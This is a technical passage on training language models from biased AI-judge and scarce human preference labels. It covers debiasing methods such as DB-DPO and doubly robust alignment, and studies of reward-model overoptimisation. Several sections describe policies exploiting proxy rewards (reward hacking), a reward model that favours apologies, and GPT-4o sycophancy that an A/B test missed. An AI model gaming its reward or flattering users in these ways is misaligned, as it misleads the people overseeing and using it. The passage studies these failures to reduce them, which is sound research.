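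This push never weakens, because the term w·m keeps falling as m becomes more negative, whereas the ordinary loss flattens out once a policy ranks a pair correctly with confidence. A large network that memorised the disputed pairs could in principle reduce the corrected loss without limit. Training on the data only once, as Xia and colleagues do in their revised experiments, makes this less likely.

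The weights are necessary because the trusted labels may belong to answers from another source. Suppose 40% of the answers from the developer's model are bulleted lists, compared with 20% in a public dataset of human comparisons. The judge's errors on lists should then count double, since 40/20 = 2, and its errors on other answers should count 60/80 = 0.75 times. For a pair, the weight is the product of the two ratios:

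w = [π_AI(y₁|x)/π_human(y₁|x)]·[π_AI(y₂|x)/π_human(y₂|x)],

where π_AI and π_human are the probabilities of an answer under the sources of the AI-labelled and the trusted pairs.

These importance weights are very unstable for whole texts. If one source gives each token a probability 1% higher than the other does, the ratio of their probabilities for a 200-token answer is 7.3. Developers also usually don't know what produced a public dataset, so Xia and colleagues estimate the ratio with a classifier that learns to tell the two kinds of answer apart. They train it on one half of the prompts and use it to compute weights for the other half, then clip the weights to between 0.8 and 1.25.

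### The disagreement rate in the bound

The theorem in the first version of the paper, from February 2026, limits how much worse the trained policy can be than the best one. Apart from factors for the penalty strength and for how well the answers overlap, the limit is of order

√(v/n_proxy) + √(v·ν/n_true) + √ν·(error in the weights),

where v measures the complexity of the set of possible policies and ν is the rate at which the judge and people disagree. No term measures the size or sparsity of δ. If the judge rarely disagrees with people, there is little to correct, so few trusted labels suffice and mistakes in the weights do little harm.

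The middle term has the form of an ordinary error rate with n_true/ν labels in place of n_true, but the formula omits constants that affect whether the correction helps. The variance of a human choice is at most 1/4, while the variance of the difference between the two labels is about ν. When ν is above 1/4, the correction adds more noise than training on the trusted labels alone would, as it did for the win rate. This includes a judge that disagrees with people a third of the time (ν = 1/3), even though n_true/ν is then three times n_true.

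### Three judges with built-in biases

In the February version, Xia and colleagues tested the method on labels they had flipped at random in 40% of pairs. Random flips favour no particular kind of answer, so this tested noise more than bias. For the December revision, they built three judges with known faults, each made of a small model and a rule that overrides it.

- For continuations of film reviews, the judge picks whichever comes first unless the model's estimates of how positive they are differ by at least 0.5.
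- For summaries of forum posts, it picks the longer one if they differ by more than 4.5 words.
- For chatbot answers, it picks the one that the judge's own language model finds more probable, if the difference is large enough. This imitates a preference for its own style.

The judges agreed with the trusted labels on only 63.0%, 63.1% and 67.1% of pairs. The experiments used between 5,000 and 14,764 training prompts, and by default 20% of the pairs had trusted labels. The policies were small, with 125 million parameters for the reviews and 1.5 billion for the other tasks. The experiments compared the method with ordinary DPO on the mixture of trusted and AI labels, and with DPO on a full set of trusted labels.

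| Task | Bias | DPO, mixed labels | DB-DPO | DPO, all labels trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Position | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Length | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | Own style | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The figures are win rates, against the starting policy for the reviews and against the dataset's own texts for the other tasks. DB-DPO closed 55% of the gap in win rate between training on mixed labels and training on fully trusted labels for the reviews, 29% for the summaries and 35% for the dialogue. The margins of error are about 1 percentage point for the first two tasks and 1.9 for the dialogue, where the improvement is borderline. These margins account only for the choice of test prompts. Each policy was trained only once, and another run might have given a somewhat different result.

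The position bias is the easiest of the three to interpret. This judge's choices on close pairs are effectively random, so the best relative result comes from the task where the deliberately introduced fault is mostly noise.

For summaries, Xia and colleagues also varied the share of trusted labels.

| Share of trusted labels | Approximate number | DPO, mixed labels | DB-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 740 | 67.1% | 69.5% |
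| 10% | 1,480 | 67.9% | 73.4% |
| 20% | 2,950 | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| 30% | 4,430 | 72.5% | 76.3% |

DB-DPO did better than the mixture at every share of trusted labels, and with 10% trusted labels it beat the mixture with 30%. A second AI judge, not used in training, also preferred DB-DPO at every share, although the difference at 5% was only 0.4 points. The smallest trusted sample was close in size to the 500 labels in the running example. But the experiments had at most 20 labelled pairs for every trusted one, whereas the developer with a million verdicts has 2,000.

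Replacing the estimated source weights with 1 reduced the win rate for summaries from 74.6% to 74.0%, which is within the margin of error. The weights could have little effect because clipping kept them close to 1. Clipping also limited the method to correcting mild differences between the two sources of answers. The theory, however, assumes that clipping never takes effect.

### What the trusted labels were

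The trusted labels in the revised experiments came from models, not people. A reward model labelled the reviews, and Claude 5.5 Haiku labelled the answers for the other two tasks. The same models supplied the win rates in the tables, so a method that moves the policy closer to Haiku's preferences scores well by construction. This is a valid test of whether the correction recovers the trusted preferences, but Haiku's labels probably vary less than those of 500 different people. Haiku is also a language model, so it may make some of the same errors as the judge, and comparing their labels wouldn't reveal those errors.

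Each judge also had a single designed fault, besides any mistakes its small model made. Maia Polo and colleagues and Wedgwood and colleagues measured many overlapping differences in real judges, which are harder for most methods to handle. In theory these make no difference to DB-DPO, because it doesn't use the shape of the bias, but these experiments don't test that.

The most important missing comparison is with DPO on the trusted labels alone. The judges disagreed with the trusted labels on 33% to 37% of pairs, well above the 25% at which plain residual correction stops improving estimates of a simple win rate. The results show that DB-DPO is a better way to use a bad judge than mixing its labels with the trusted ones, but not whether using the judge is better than training on the trusted labels alone.

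### DIPO and doubly robust alignment

Xia and colleagues' second method gives some indirect evidence on this question. It builds on identity preference optimisation (IPO), which trains a policy to maximise the probability that its answers beat the starting policy's, minus a penalty for moving too far from that policy. Unlike DPO, IPO does not require the Bradley–Terry formula to be correct. The debiased version, DIPO, has the AI judge compare new answers from the two policies, then subtracts the judge's weighted average error on the trusted pairs. Here the weights must change with the policy during training.

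DIPO improved on IPO with mixed labels on all three tasks when Haiku or the reward model did the scoring. It did not always do so when scored by the second judge, GPT-6 Luna. For summaries, DIPO raised the win rate from 65.6% to 69.8% as judged by Haiku, but lowered it from 67.7% to 67.0% as judged by GPT-6 Luna. With 30% trusted labels, DIPO was more than 5 points behind IPO under GPT-6 Luna. More trusted labels should improve the correction, so this suggests that training was unstable or that DIPO had learned something specific to Haiku.

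A third version, DIPO+, adds λ times an estimate of the same probability made from the trusted labels alone, so λ = 0 gives plain DIPO. For summaries, the win rate was 69.8% with λ = 0, 72.6% with 0.5, 75.8% with 1 and 75.7% with 1.5. GPT-6 Luna's figures rose with each increase in λ, from 67.0% to 73.1%.

This pattern is expected from the table of multipliers. Adding the trusted-only estimate is equivalent to reducing k from 1 to 1/(1 + λ), so λ = 1.5 corresponds to k = 0.4. For a judge with 63% agreement and evenly matched policies, the best k is only about 0.26, or a λ of nearly 3. When estimating a win rate, using such a judge helps only as much as having 7% more trusted labels. Part of the improvement could have another cause, though, because adding a second term also gives the preferences more weight relative to the distance penalty.

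*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used the same structure earlier for a different problem, in which all the comparisons come from people but the developer's preference model may be wrong. The method estimates how often a new policy's answers would beat those of the policy that generated the data. It adds the preference model's average error on the human comparisons to the model's prediction, weighting each error by how much more probable the new policy makes the answer. With an AI judge as the preference model, this is essentially DIPO.

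"Doubly robust" means that the estimate is right in the long run if either the preference model or the assumed source of the answers is right. In the error bound, the bias depends on the product of the two mistakes:

(error in the answer probabilities) × (error in the preference model).

A developer who generated the answers with their own model knows these probabilities exactly, so they can use an arbitrarily bad judge without adding bias. If the answers come from a public dataset, the developer has to estimate the probabilities, and errors in those estimates matter less when the judge is better.

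Xu and colleagues tested this by replacing the preference model with random numbers between 0 and 1. On a film-review task where a trained policy's true win rate was 68.1%, the error still became small with a moderately large sample if the answer probabilities were correct. It also became small when the preference model was correct but the probabilities were wrong. When both were wrong, the error was much larger and barely fell beyond 800 comparisons.

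Their training method, DRPO, also did well on summaries, winning 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons against seven variants of DPO, according to an AI judge. In that experiment, the starting policy assumed in training didn't match the source of the data, which is the situation the method was designed for. In dialogue, the version that used a Bradley–Terry preference model was only about as good as ordinary DPO. These experiments support the weighted correction in general, but they don't combine a large set of cheap labels with a small set of trusted ones.

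### No comparison with the LASSO

None of these four studies compares its method with a LASSO correction of a language-model reward. Xia and colleagues compare theirs with DPO and IPO. Xu and colleagues compare theirs with PPO (a standard reinforcement-learning method), DPO and seven DPO variants. The two evaluation studies estimate averages rather than coefficients. These experiments therefore don't show which correction a developer with 500 human labels should prefer.

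The three built-in biases would make an easy first comparison between a LASSO and DB-DPO, though the result would probably depend on the features. If the features include word count, the judge's own probability for each answer, and an intercept for position, a LASSO with a few hundred labels should do very well, even though its correction is linear and the judges' rules have thresholds. DB-DPO would not benefit from the biases being simple. If the only features are a network's representation, DB-DPO has an advantage because it does not depend on the bias having a particular shape.

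The developer can combine these methods. Residual correction can use any prediction in place of the judge's verdict, including one from a reward model already corrected with the LASSO or ridge. If the LASSO has found the main faults, the remaining errors vary less, so the final estimate is more precise. Even if it has missed many small faults, the residual step removes their average effect. The two steps need separate human labels, because a model's errors look too small on the labels that trained it. The developer can split the 500 labels in half, fit the correction on each half, measure its errors on the other, and average the results.

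## When the bias changes with the policy being trained

The 500 human labels in the running example cover only answers from before training. Their usefulness as the policy changes depends on whether the bias stays the same.

### A fixed linear bias slows training but does not reverse it

Suppose the features φ of the starting policy's answers are independent and standard normal, people's reward is β_true·φ, and the fitted reward is β̂·φ. Training moves the mean of the features and leaves their spread alone. A shift of distance D has a KL divergence from the starting policy of K = D²/2 nats, so a budget of K nats buys a distance of √(2K). Maximising the fitted reward spends all of this distance in the direction of β̂, and the average true reward gains

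√(2K)·‖β_true‖·cos θ,

where θ is the angle between β_true and β̂.

In the 200-feature example, suppose the squared true coefficients sum to 4, the squared biases sum to 1, and the bias vector is at right angles to the true coefficients. The cosine between the proxy's coefficients and the true ones is then 2/√5, or 0.89, so the uncorrected proxy achieves 89% of a perfect reward model's gain at the same KL budget. The best ridge correction raises this to about 93%. If only four features are biased, the best LASSO correction raises it to about 97%. For a given budget, only the direction of the reward model's coefficients matters, not their size, and angle-based transfer takes that direction from the proxy.

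As long as θ is below 90 degrees, more training always increases both the fitted and the true reward, though the gap between them grows throughout. A growing gap is therefore not enough to conclude that training has gone too far. If θ exceeds 90 degrees, which requires the bias vector to be longer than the vector of true coefficients, the true reward falls from the first step.

### A bias that the first labels cannot reveal

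Now suppose people like longer answers only up to a point. Let x be answer length, standardised to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the starting policy. The true reward is x − x²/4 and the proxy reward is x. Training shifts the mean of x as before.

| Mean of x | KL (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward | Bias δ for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
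| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.75 | −1.5 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 | −2 |

At the starting policy, the term −x²/4 lowers the reward of very short answers as much as that of very long ones, so it doesn't change the slope of the best straight-line fit. The slope is 1 for both people and the proxy, so the bias is zero, and neither the LASSO nor ridge can find anything to correct, however many labels the developer buys. At a mean of 2, the line for people is flat and the bias is −1. Beyond this point the policy overoptimises, meaning that training continues to raise the proxy reward while the true reward falls. At a mean of 4, the true reward has lost everything it gained.

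A developer who suspects the bend can add x² as a feature. With 400 labels and noise of standard deviation 2, its standardised coefficient is −0.35 with a standard error of 0.1, which is large enough to detect. But a developer who doesn't suspect it would have to add all 20,100 squares and products of the 200 features. That would raise the usual LASSO threshold to about 0.45, so the LASSO would probably miss the bend. Adding x² also helps only if the bend is visible in ordinary answers. If people's reward rose steadily up to x = 3 and then began to fall, about one of the 1,000 answers in 500 comparisons would lie beyond the turning point.

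The change in the bias can be sparse or dense. Suppose every feature has the same kind of bend, so that when training moves feature j by m_j, the bias in that feature changes by −m_j/2. At 2 nats the policy has moved a distance of 2. If it moved equally in four features, δ is −0.5 in each of them, and if it moved equally in all 200, δ is −0.07 in each. These are the same sizes as in the concentrated and spread versions of the earlier example, so with 400 labels on the new answers, the LASSO would remove more than half of the squared error in the four-feature case and almost none in the 200-feature case. The policy moves in the direction of β̂, which can be non-zero in every feature even when the initial bias is sparse, so a bias that starts sparse may not stay sparse.

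### Gao and colleagues' measurements

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the standard measurement of overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a policy against each proxy with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the highest-scoring one. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

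Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the true reward followed

- d·(α − β·d) for best-of-n, and
- d·(α − β·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. They arrived at these formulas by trying many, which is usually a reason for caution. But they had settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, at about 10 nats.

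The length example follows the best-of-n formula exactly, with α = √2 and β = 1/2, so one bend in people's reward is enough to produce this shape. Under the best-of-n formula, the gain falls to zero at four times the KL divergence at which it peaks. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the decline is more gradual, and the gain reaches zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak.

Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to different kinds of error. Selecting answers partly on noise makes the true reward rise more slowly than the proxy reward, which affects α. They attribute β mostly to answers outside the range of the training data, with length again as their example. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. A policy five times as large peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A KL penalty made training stop earlier on the same curve without improving it, though they warn that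 this may depend on their settings.

Reward models of all sizes did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, so a developer with 500 human labels has good reason to start from the proxy model rather than train a new one on those labels. Correcting the proxy may take fewer than 2,000 labels, because a correction may have far fewer unknowns.

The experiment included nothing like a biased AI judge. All labels came from the model that defined the true reward, so the proxies were wrong only because they were small or had too little data. More labels reduced the overoptimisation, but more verdicts from a biased judge would not remove its bias.

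### More recent evidence

DPO has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing overoptimisation in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges quality. Penalising length, a commonly suspected source of bias, changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but it did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), quality can start to decline before the first pass through the training data is complete.

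Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move given the number of comparisons M. In their model, the rewards of different answers are independent normal values with standard deviation σ, and a prompt makes each answer relevant with probability p. The gain in true reward is then at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K is the same √(2K) as in the linear example. The limit from M arises because M comparisons give information about at most 2M answers, and the best of N independent normal values is only about σ·√(2·log N) above the average. With p = 1, 500 comparisons are enough for a KL budget of about 7 nats, and a million are enough for about 14.5. This 2,000-fold increase in labels raises the maximum gain by only 45%.

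Independent rewards are a strong assumption, because a label on one answer then gives no information about any other. Features are used so that it can. If the reward really is linear in the features, 500 labels give some information about every possible answer, and the limit from M no longer applies.

The formula nevertheless did well in experiments. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the highest true reward followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M. Plain log M reached 0.990, too close to tell the two logarithmic forms apart, but the square root fitted better for the larger proxies. The curve kept its shape when random noise changed a third of the labels. The experiments only selected or reweighted sampled answers,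 up to about 8 nats, and did not train a policy. They also took 300 comparisons from each prompt, so the smallest dataset covered just two prompts, whereas a developer would normally spread 500 labels over many more.

Overoptimisation doesn't always occur, at least within a short run. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps against a judge with calibrated probabilities, on questions with an answer key. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy throughout. The comparison used all 25,600 answers that the policy produced in a run, including those that training had changed. The result is encouraging for tasks where an answer is either right or wrong, but preferences about style or tone are more likely to involve features that people like only in moderation.

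### Discouraging answers that the reward model may misjudge

If the reward model becomes unreliable as the policy changes, the developer can limit the change. A KL penalty does this crudely, because it penalises harmless changes in wording as much as harmful ones. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, instead train a reward model with a compressed internal representation that discards information irrelevant to preferences. They then penalise answers that lie far from the starting policy's answers in that representation, measuring distance relative to the spread of the starting policy's answers in each direction. They also use the share of outliers as a warning sign during training.

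In the length example, a 1% outlier test flags 6% of answers at a mean length of 1, 28% at the true reward's peak and 92% at a mean length of 4. The test gives a warning well before the true reward falls below its starting value, but it would also do so if the true reward had no bend and answers were still improving with length. Distance alone can't separate useful novelty from exploitation in this case, though Miao and colleagues report that it largely can in their representation. Across four language models and 15 datasets, they found that exploitative answers were clear outliers, while normal answers from the trained policy stayed close to those from the starting policy.

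Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the fact that the last layer of a reward model is linear. The policy writes several answers to a prompt, and training makes an answer more likely if its score is above the group's average. For each answer they calculate

(difference between its score and the group average) / (distance of its features from the group average).

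Dividing an answer's lead by its distance from the average gives the smallest change in the last layer's coefficients that would reverse the direction of the update. An answer that leads by 0.6 and lies a distance of 3 from the average has a value of 0.2, so a small error in certain coefficients could cause training to reinforce an answer it should discourage. The method gives such answers less weight. In most of the experiments with summaries and chatbot answers, it had the highest win rate among the methods compared, according to a larger reward model.

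If people's reward is linear in the same features and the remaining bias vector has length 0.5, every update for which this quantity exceeds 0.5 goes in the right direction. This guarantee holds whether or not the bias is sparse, but it fails when the reward is not linear in those features, because the bias vector then grows as the policy changes.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) goes further and updates the reward model during training, using the policy's internal representations. In one case, the original reward model had learned to give high scores to answers that contained apologies. None of these methods collects new human judgements, so they can detect an unfamiliar answer and treat it cautiously, but they can't determine whether people like it.

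### Reweighting the old labels

The old labels may still contain some of the missing information. In the length example, a few of the starting policy's answers are already as long as a typical answer when the mean is 2. Giving these answers more weight makes the labelled set resemble the new policy's answers, and the best-fitting straight line through the weighted labels then has the correct slope, zero.

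Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, turn this idea into a training procedure. They train a policy, retrain the reward model on the original comparisons with new weights, and continue training the policy against the new reward model. As in DB-DPO, each comparison's importance weight is the product of two ratios, one for each answer. Here each ratio is the answer's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting policy.

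They prove that with unlimited comparisons the result approaches the best reward model of its type for the current policy, even if no model of that type can match people's preferences everywhere. With a finite number of comparisons, the error bound is proportional to the largest possible weight.

Large weights are the main difficulty, because if a few labels have most of the weight, the fit is as noisy as if the others didn't exist. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², which equals the number of labels when all the weights are equal and approaches 1 when one label has nearly all the weight. In the length example, it is about n·exp(−2K) for ratings of single answers and about n·exp(−4K) for comparisons, because each comparison's weight is a product of two ratios.

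| Mean of x | KL (nats) | Effective number out of 500 ratings | Effective number out of 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 389 | 303 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 184 | 68 |
| 1.5 | 1.125 | 53 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 | Below 1 |

The formula gives less than 1 in the last row because it describes the average over many samples. In an actual sample, one or two comparisons would determine the result. So 500 comparisons are almost useless when the policy reaches the peak, which is where the developer most needs to know the slope.

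*The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) gives a more lenient rule, showing that about exp(KL) samples are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate under fairly general conditions. The KL divergence for a comparison is twice that for one answer, so 500 comparisons reach this threshold at about 3.1 nats per answer. The rules differ because a few rare, very large weights can make the average squared error very large while having little effect on the typical error. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) shows that the requirement based on squared weights is never below exp(KL) and can be arbitrarily far above it. The guarantee for the exp(KL) rule also improves slowly beyond the threshold, so halving the error bound takes 16 times as many samples.

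Importance weighting needs far more samples for whole texts than for a single feature. If a trained policy diverges by 0.1 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a KL divergence of 20 nats, which requires about exp(20), or 485 million, samples. A pair of such answers requires about exp(40), or 2 × 10¹⁷. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) suggests making the target distribution more similar to the source when samples are too few. Ackermann and colleagues do something similar by raising every weight to the power 0.001. A weight of exp(40) then becomes 1.04, so the comparisons count almost equally.

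Their results are still good. With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model writing summaries, the average win rate over three runs rose from 62.9% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 73.6% with two rounds of retraining. With Qwen 2.5 it rose from 80.5% to 89.6%. On chatbot answers it rose by only about three points. The win rates come from the same reward model that labelled the training data, but a separate experiment with GPT-4.1 Nano in this role also showed a large improvement, from 57.0% to 70.4%.

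It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. The method also resets the KL penalty in each round, so that it measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, while the full method reached 68.6% with one retraining and 71.7% with two. Resetting the penalty without any reweighting therefore achieved about two thirds of the gain seen with two retrainings. Other exponents between 0.001 and 0.03 gave win rates from 70.0% to 74.3% with no consistent trend, which suggests that win rates vary by several points between runs by chance. Ackermann and colleagues do not report results for a reward model retrained with exactly equal weights, which would show whether the weights matter. The best evidence for the principle is their two-dimensional example with unmodified weights, where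 the method came close to the optimum and ordinary training stalled.

The language-model experiments also used 278,496 comparisons. The developer with 500 can expect much less from reweighting, unless the weights depend only on a few features that matter. If the bias depends only on length, weighting by the ratio of length distributions is enough, and the KL divergence between those distributions can't exceed the divergence between the distributions of full texts. The same trade-off applies to the weights in DB-DPO and DIPO, and therefore to residual correction.

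### Collecting labels from the current policy

A developer who collects fresh human labels doesn't need the weights. Suppose that in each round the developer fits a straight line to new labels and then trains the policy to maximise the fitted reward minus its KL divergence from the latest policy. In the length example, each round moves the mean by the fitted slope, so the mean goes from 0 to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.88, and the gain in true reward rises to 0.75, 0.94, 0.98 and almost 1. If the developer keeps using the first reward model, the mean goes to 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the gain is back to zero after the fourth round.

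Gao and colleagues derived a similar prediction from their formula for reinforcement learning. At the distance where a single round would peak, k rounds with fresh labels multiply the gain by 1 + log k, which is 1.7 for two rounds and 2.4 for four. This assumes α and β stay the same from round to round.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of RLHF on a small policy of 410 million parameters. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model took the place of human labellers and labelled new answers to 1,000 instructions. Overoptimisation decreased over the rounds, but the gains faded after three, and a little overoptimisation remained after four. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice. Training that continued from the latest policy often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Training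 the proxy reward model on the labels from all rounds worked much better than training it on only the latest ones.

*Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) gives a reason to keep old labels. It studies cases where an answer must meet two conditions, such as correct format and correct content, and a separate checker scores the format. As the policy masters the format, nearly all the remaining failures are in content. If the developer tests the format checker by how well it separates successes from failures, even a perfect checker seems to get worse. In one experiment with maths problems, the perfect checker's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.52 as the policy improved.

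If a developer responds by retraining the checker on the policy's latest answers, the checker can get worse, because those answers contain hardly any examples of bad format. In experiments with heart recordings, this retraining made the checker worse on answers from other models. Cieślak and Łubiński prevented this by keeping old failures in the data. A correction for length could get worse in the same way, because once the policy stops writing overlong answers, the newest labels can't show that people dislike them.

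Pooling can give a linear correction the wrong slope, though. In the length example, equal numbers of labels from means 0 and 2 give a pooled slope of 0.5, but the right slope for the current policy is 0. A neural network can learn the bend from the pooled data, and so can a linear model with x² as a feature. Without such a feature, the developer can treat the last round's corrected model as the new proxy and use the LASSO or ridge to estimate only the latest change from the fresh labels. The LASSO is a good choice if the policy has changed in only a few ways that matter to people.

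### Which answers people should label

The proxy can also help choose the answers. In *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) measure how well a policy π covers the best policy π* with a coverage coefficient, the average of π*(y|x)/π(y|x) over answers from π*. The coefficient equals 1 if the policies are identical and grows when π rarely produces answers that are common under π*. It is also the reciprocal of the effective share of ratings in the table, so it is about 55 at 2 nats in the length example.

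Their main observation is that the KL penalty links coverage to quality. Let R be the largest possible reward and c the strength of the penalty. If a policy's penalised reward is lower than the best possible by an amount g, its coverage coefficient is at most

1 + κ·g/c,

where κ grows roughly as exp(2R/c). A policy that is nearly as good as the best one must therefore also write similar answers. Without a penalty this fails, because two policies can be equally good and never write the same answer.

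Huang and colleagues conclude that a developer with several imperfect reward models should train a policy on each, estimate which policy people like best, and collect new labels on its answers. The developer can later train a policy on the new labels and add it to the candidates. They prove that the average loss eventually falls as one over the square root of the number of labels, regardless of how many answers are possible. In practice, they compare policies by win rate, which takes fewer labels to estimate than a policy's value.

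The theorem's guarantee is weak when R is large relative to c. With R = c, κ is about 9, and a policy within 0.1·c of the best has a coefficient below 2. With R = 10·c, the bound on the coefficient for the same gap is about 49 million. But the advice doesn't depend on these constants, and it makes the proxy useful even if the proxy's coefficients are badly wrong, because the proxy only needs to produce a policy whose answers are worth labelling.

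A policy trained in a learned simulator can exploit small errors in the simulated physics. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, train the simulator against the policy for which its predictions are worst, and collect new data where that policy goes. In control tasks, this reduced prediction errors in the important regions by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. They propose the same approach for reward models, where it means looking for the answers that would do the most damage, but they test it only on simulators. Labels chosen this way are not a random sample of the policy's answers, so a developer who also uses residual correction has to account for how the answers were selected.

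### Dividing 500 labels

In the length example, 250 ratings collected at a mean of 2 contain about 27 times as much information about the slope there as 500 reweighted ratings from the starting policy. Saving part of the rating budget for later therefore makes sense, even if it makes the first correction less precise.

Too many rounds are also a problem, because each round then has too few labels to detect the bias. With 200 features and noise of standard deviation 2, the usual LASSO threshold is about 0.41 with 250 labels and 0.58 with 125. At a mean of 1, where the bias is −0.5, LASSO would just detect it with two rounds of 250 labels but miss it with four rounds of 125. At a mean of 2 the bias is −1, and 125 labels per round are enough. A developer with few labels should let the policy move far enough to make the change in bias detectable, but not much farther.

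Some labels may be better used to decide when to stop training. People can compare the current policy's answers with those of an earlier version, and 100 comparisons measure the win rate with a standard error of 5 percentage points. These comparisons can detect a substantial decline even if the bias is dense or nonlinear, though they don't reveal which features are biased. They have to come from the people whose judgement counts as the ground truth, since an A/B test on ordinary users failed to catch GPT-4o's sycophancy.
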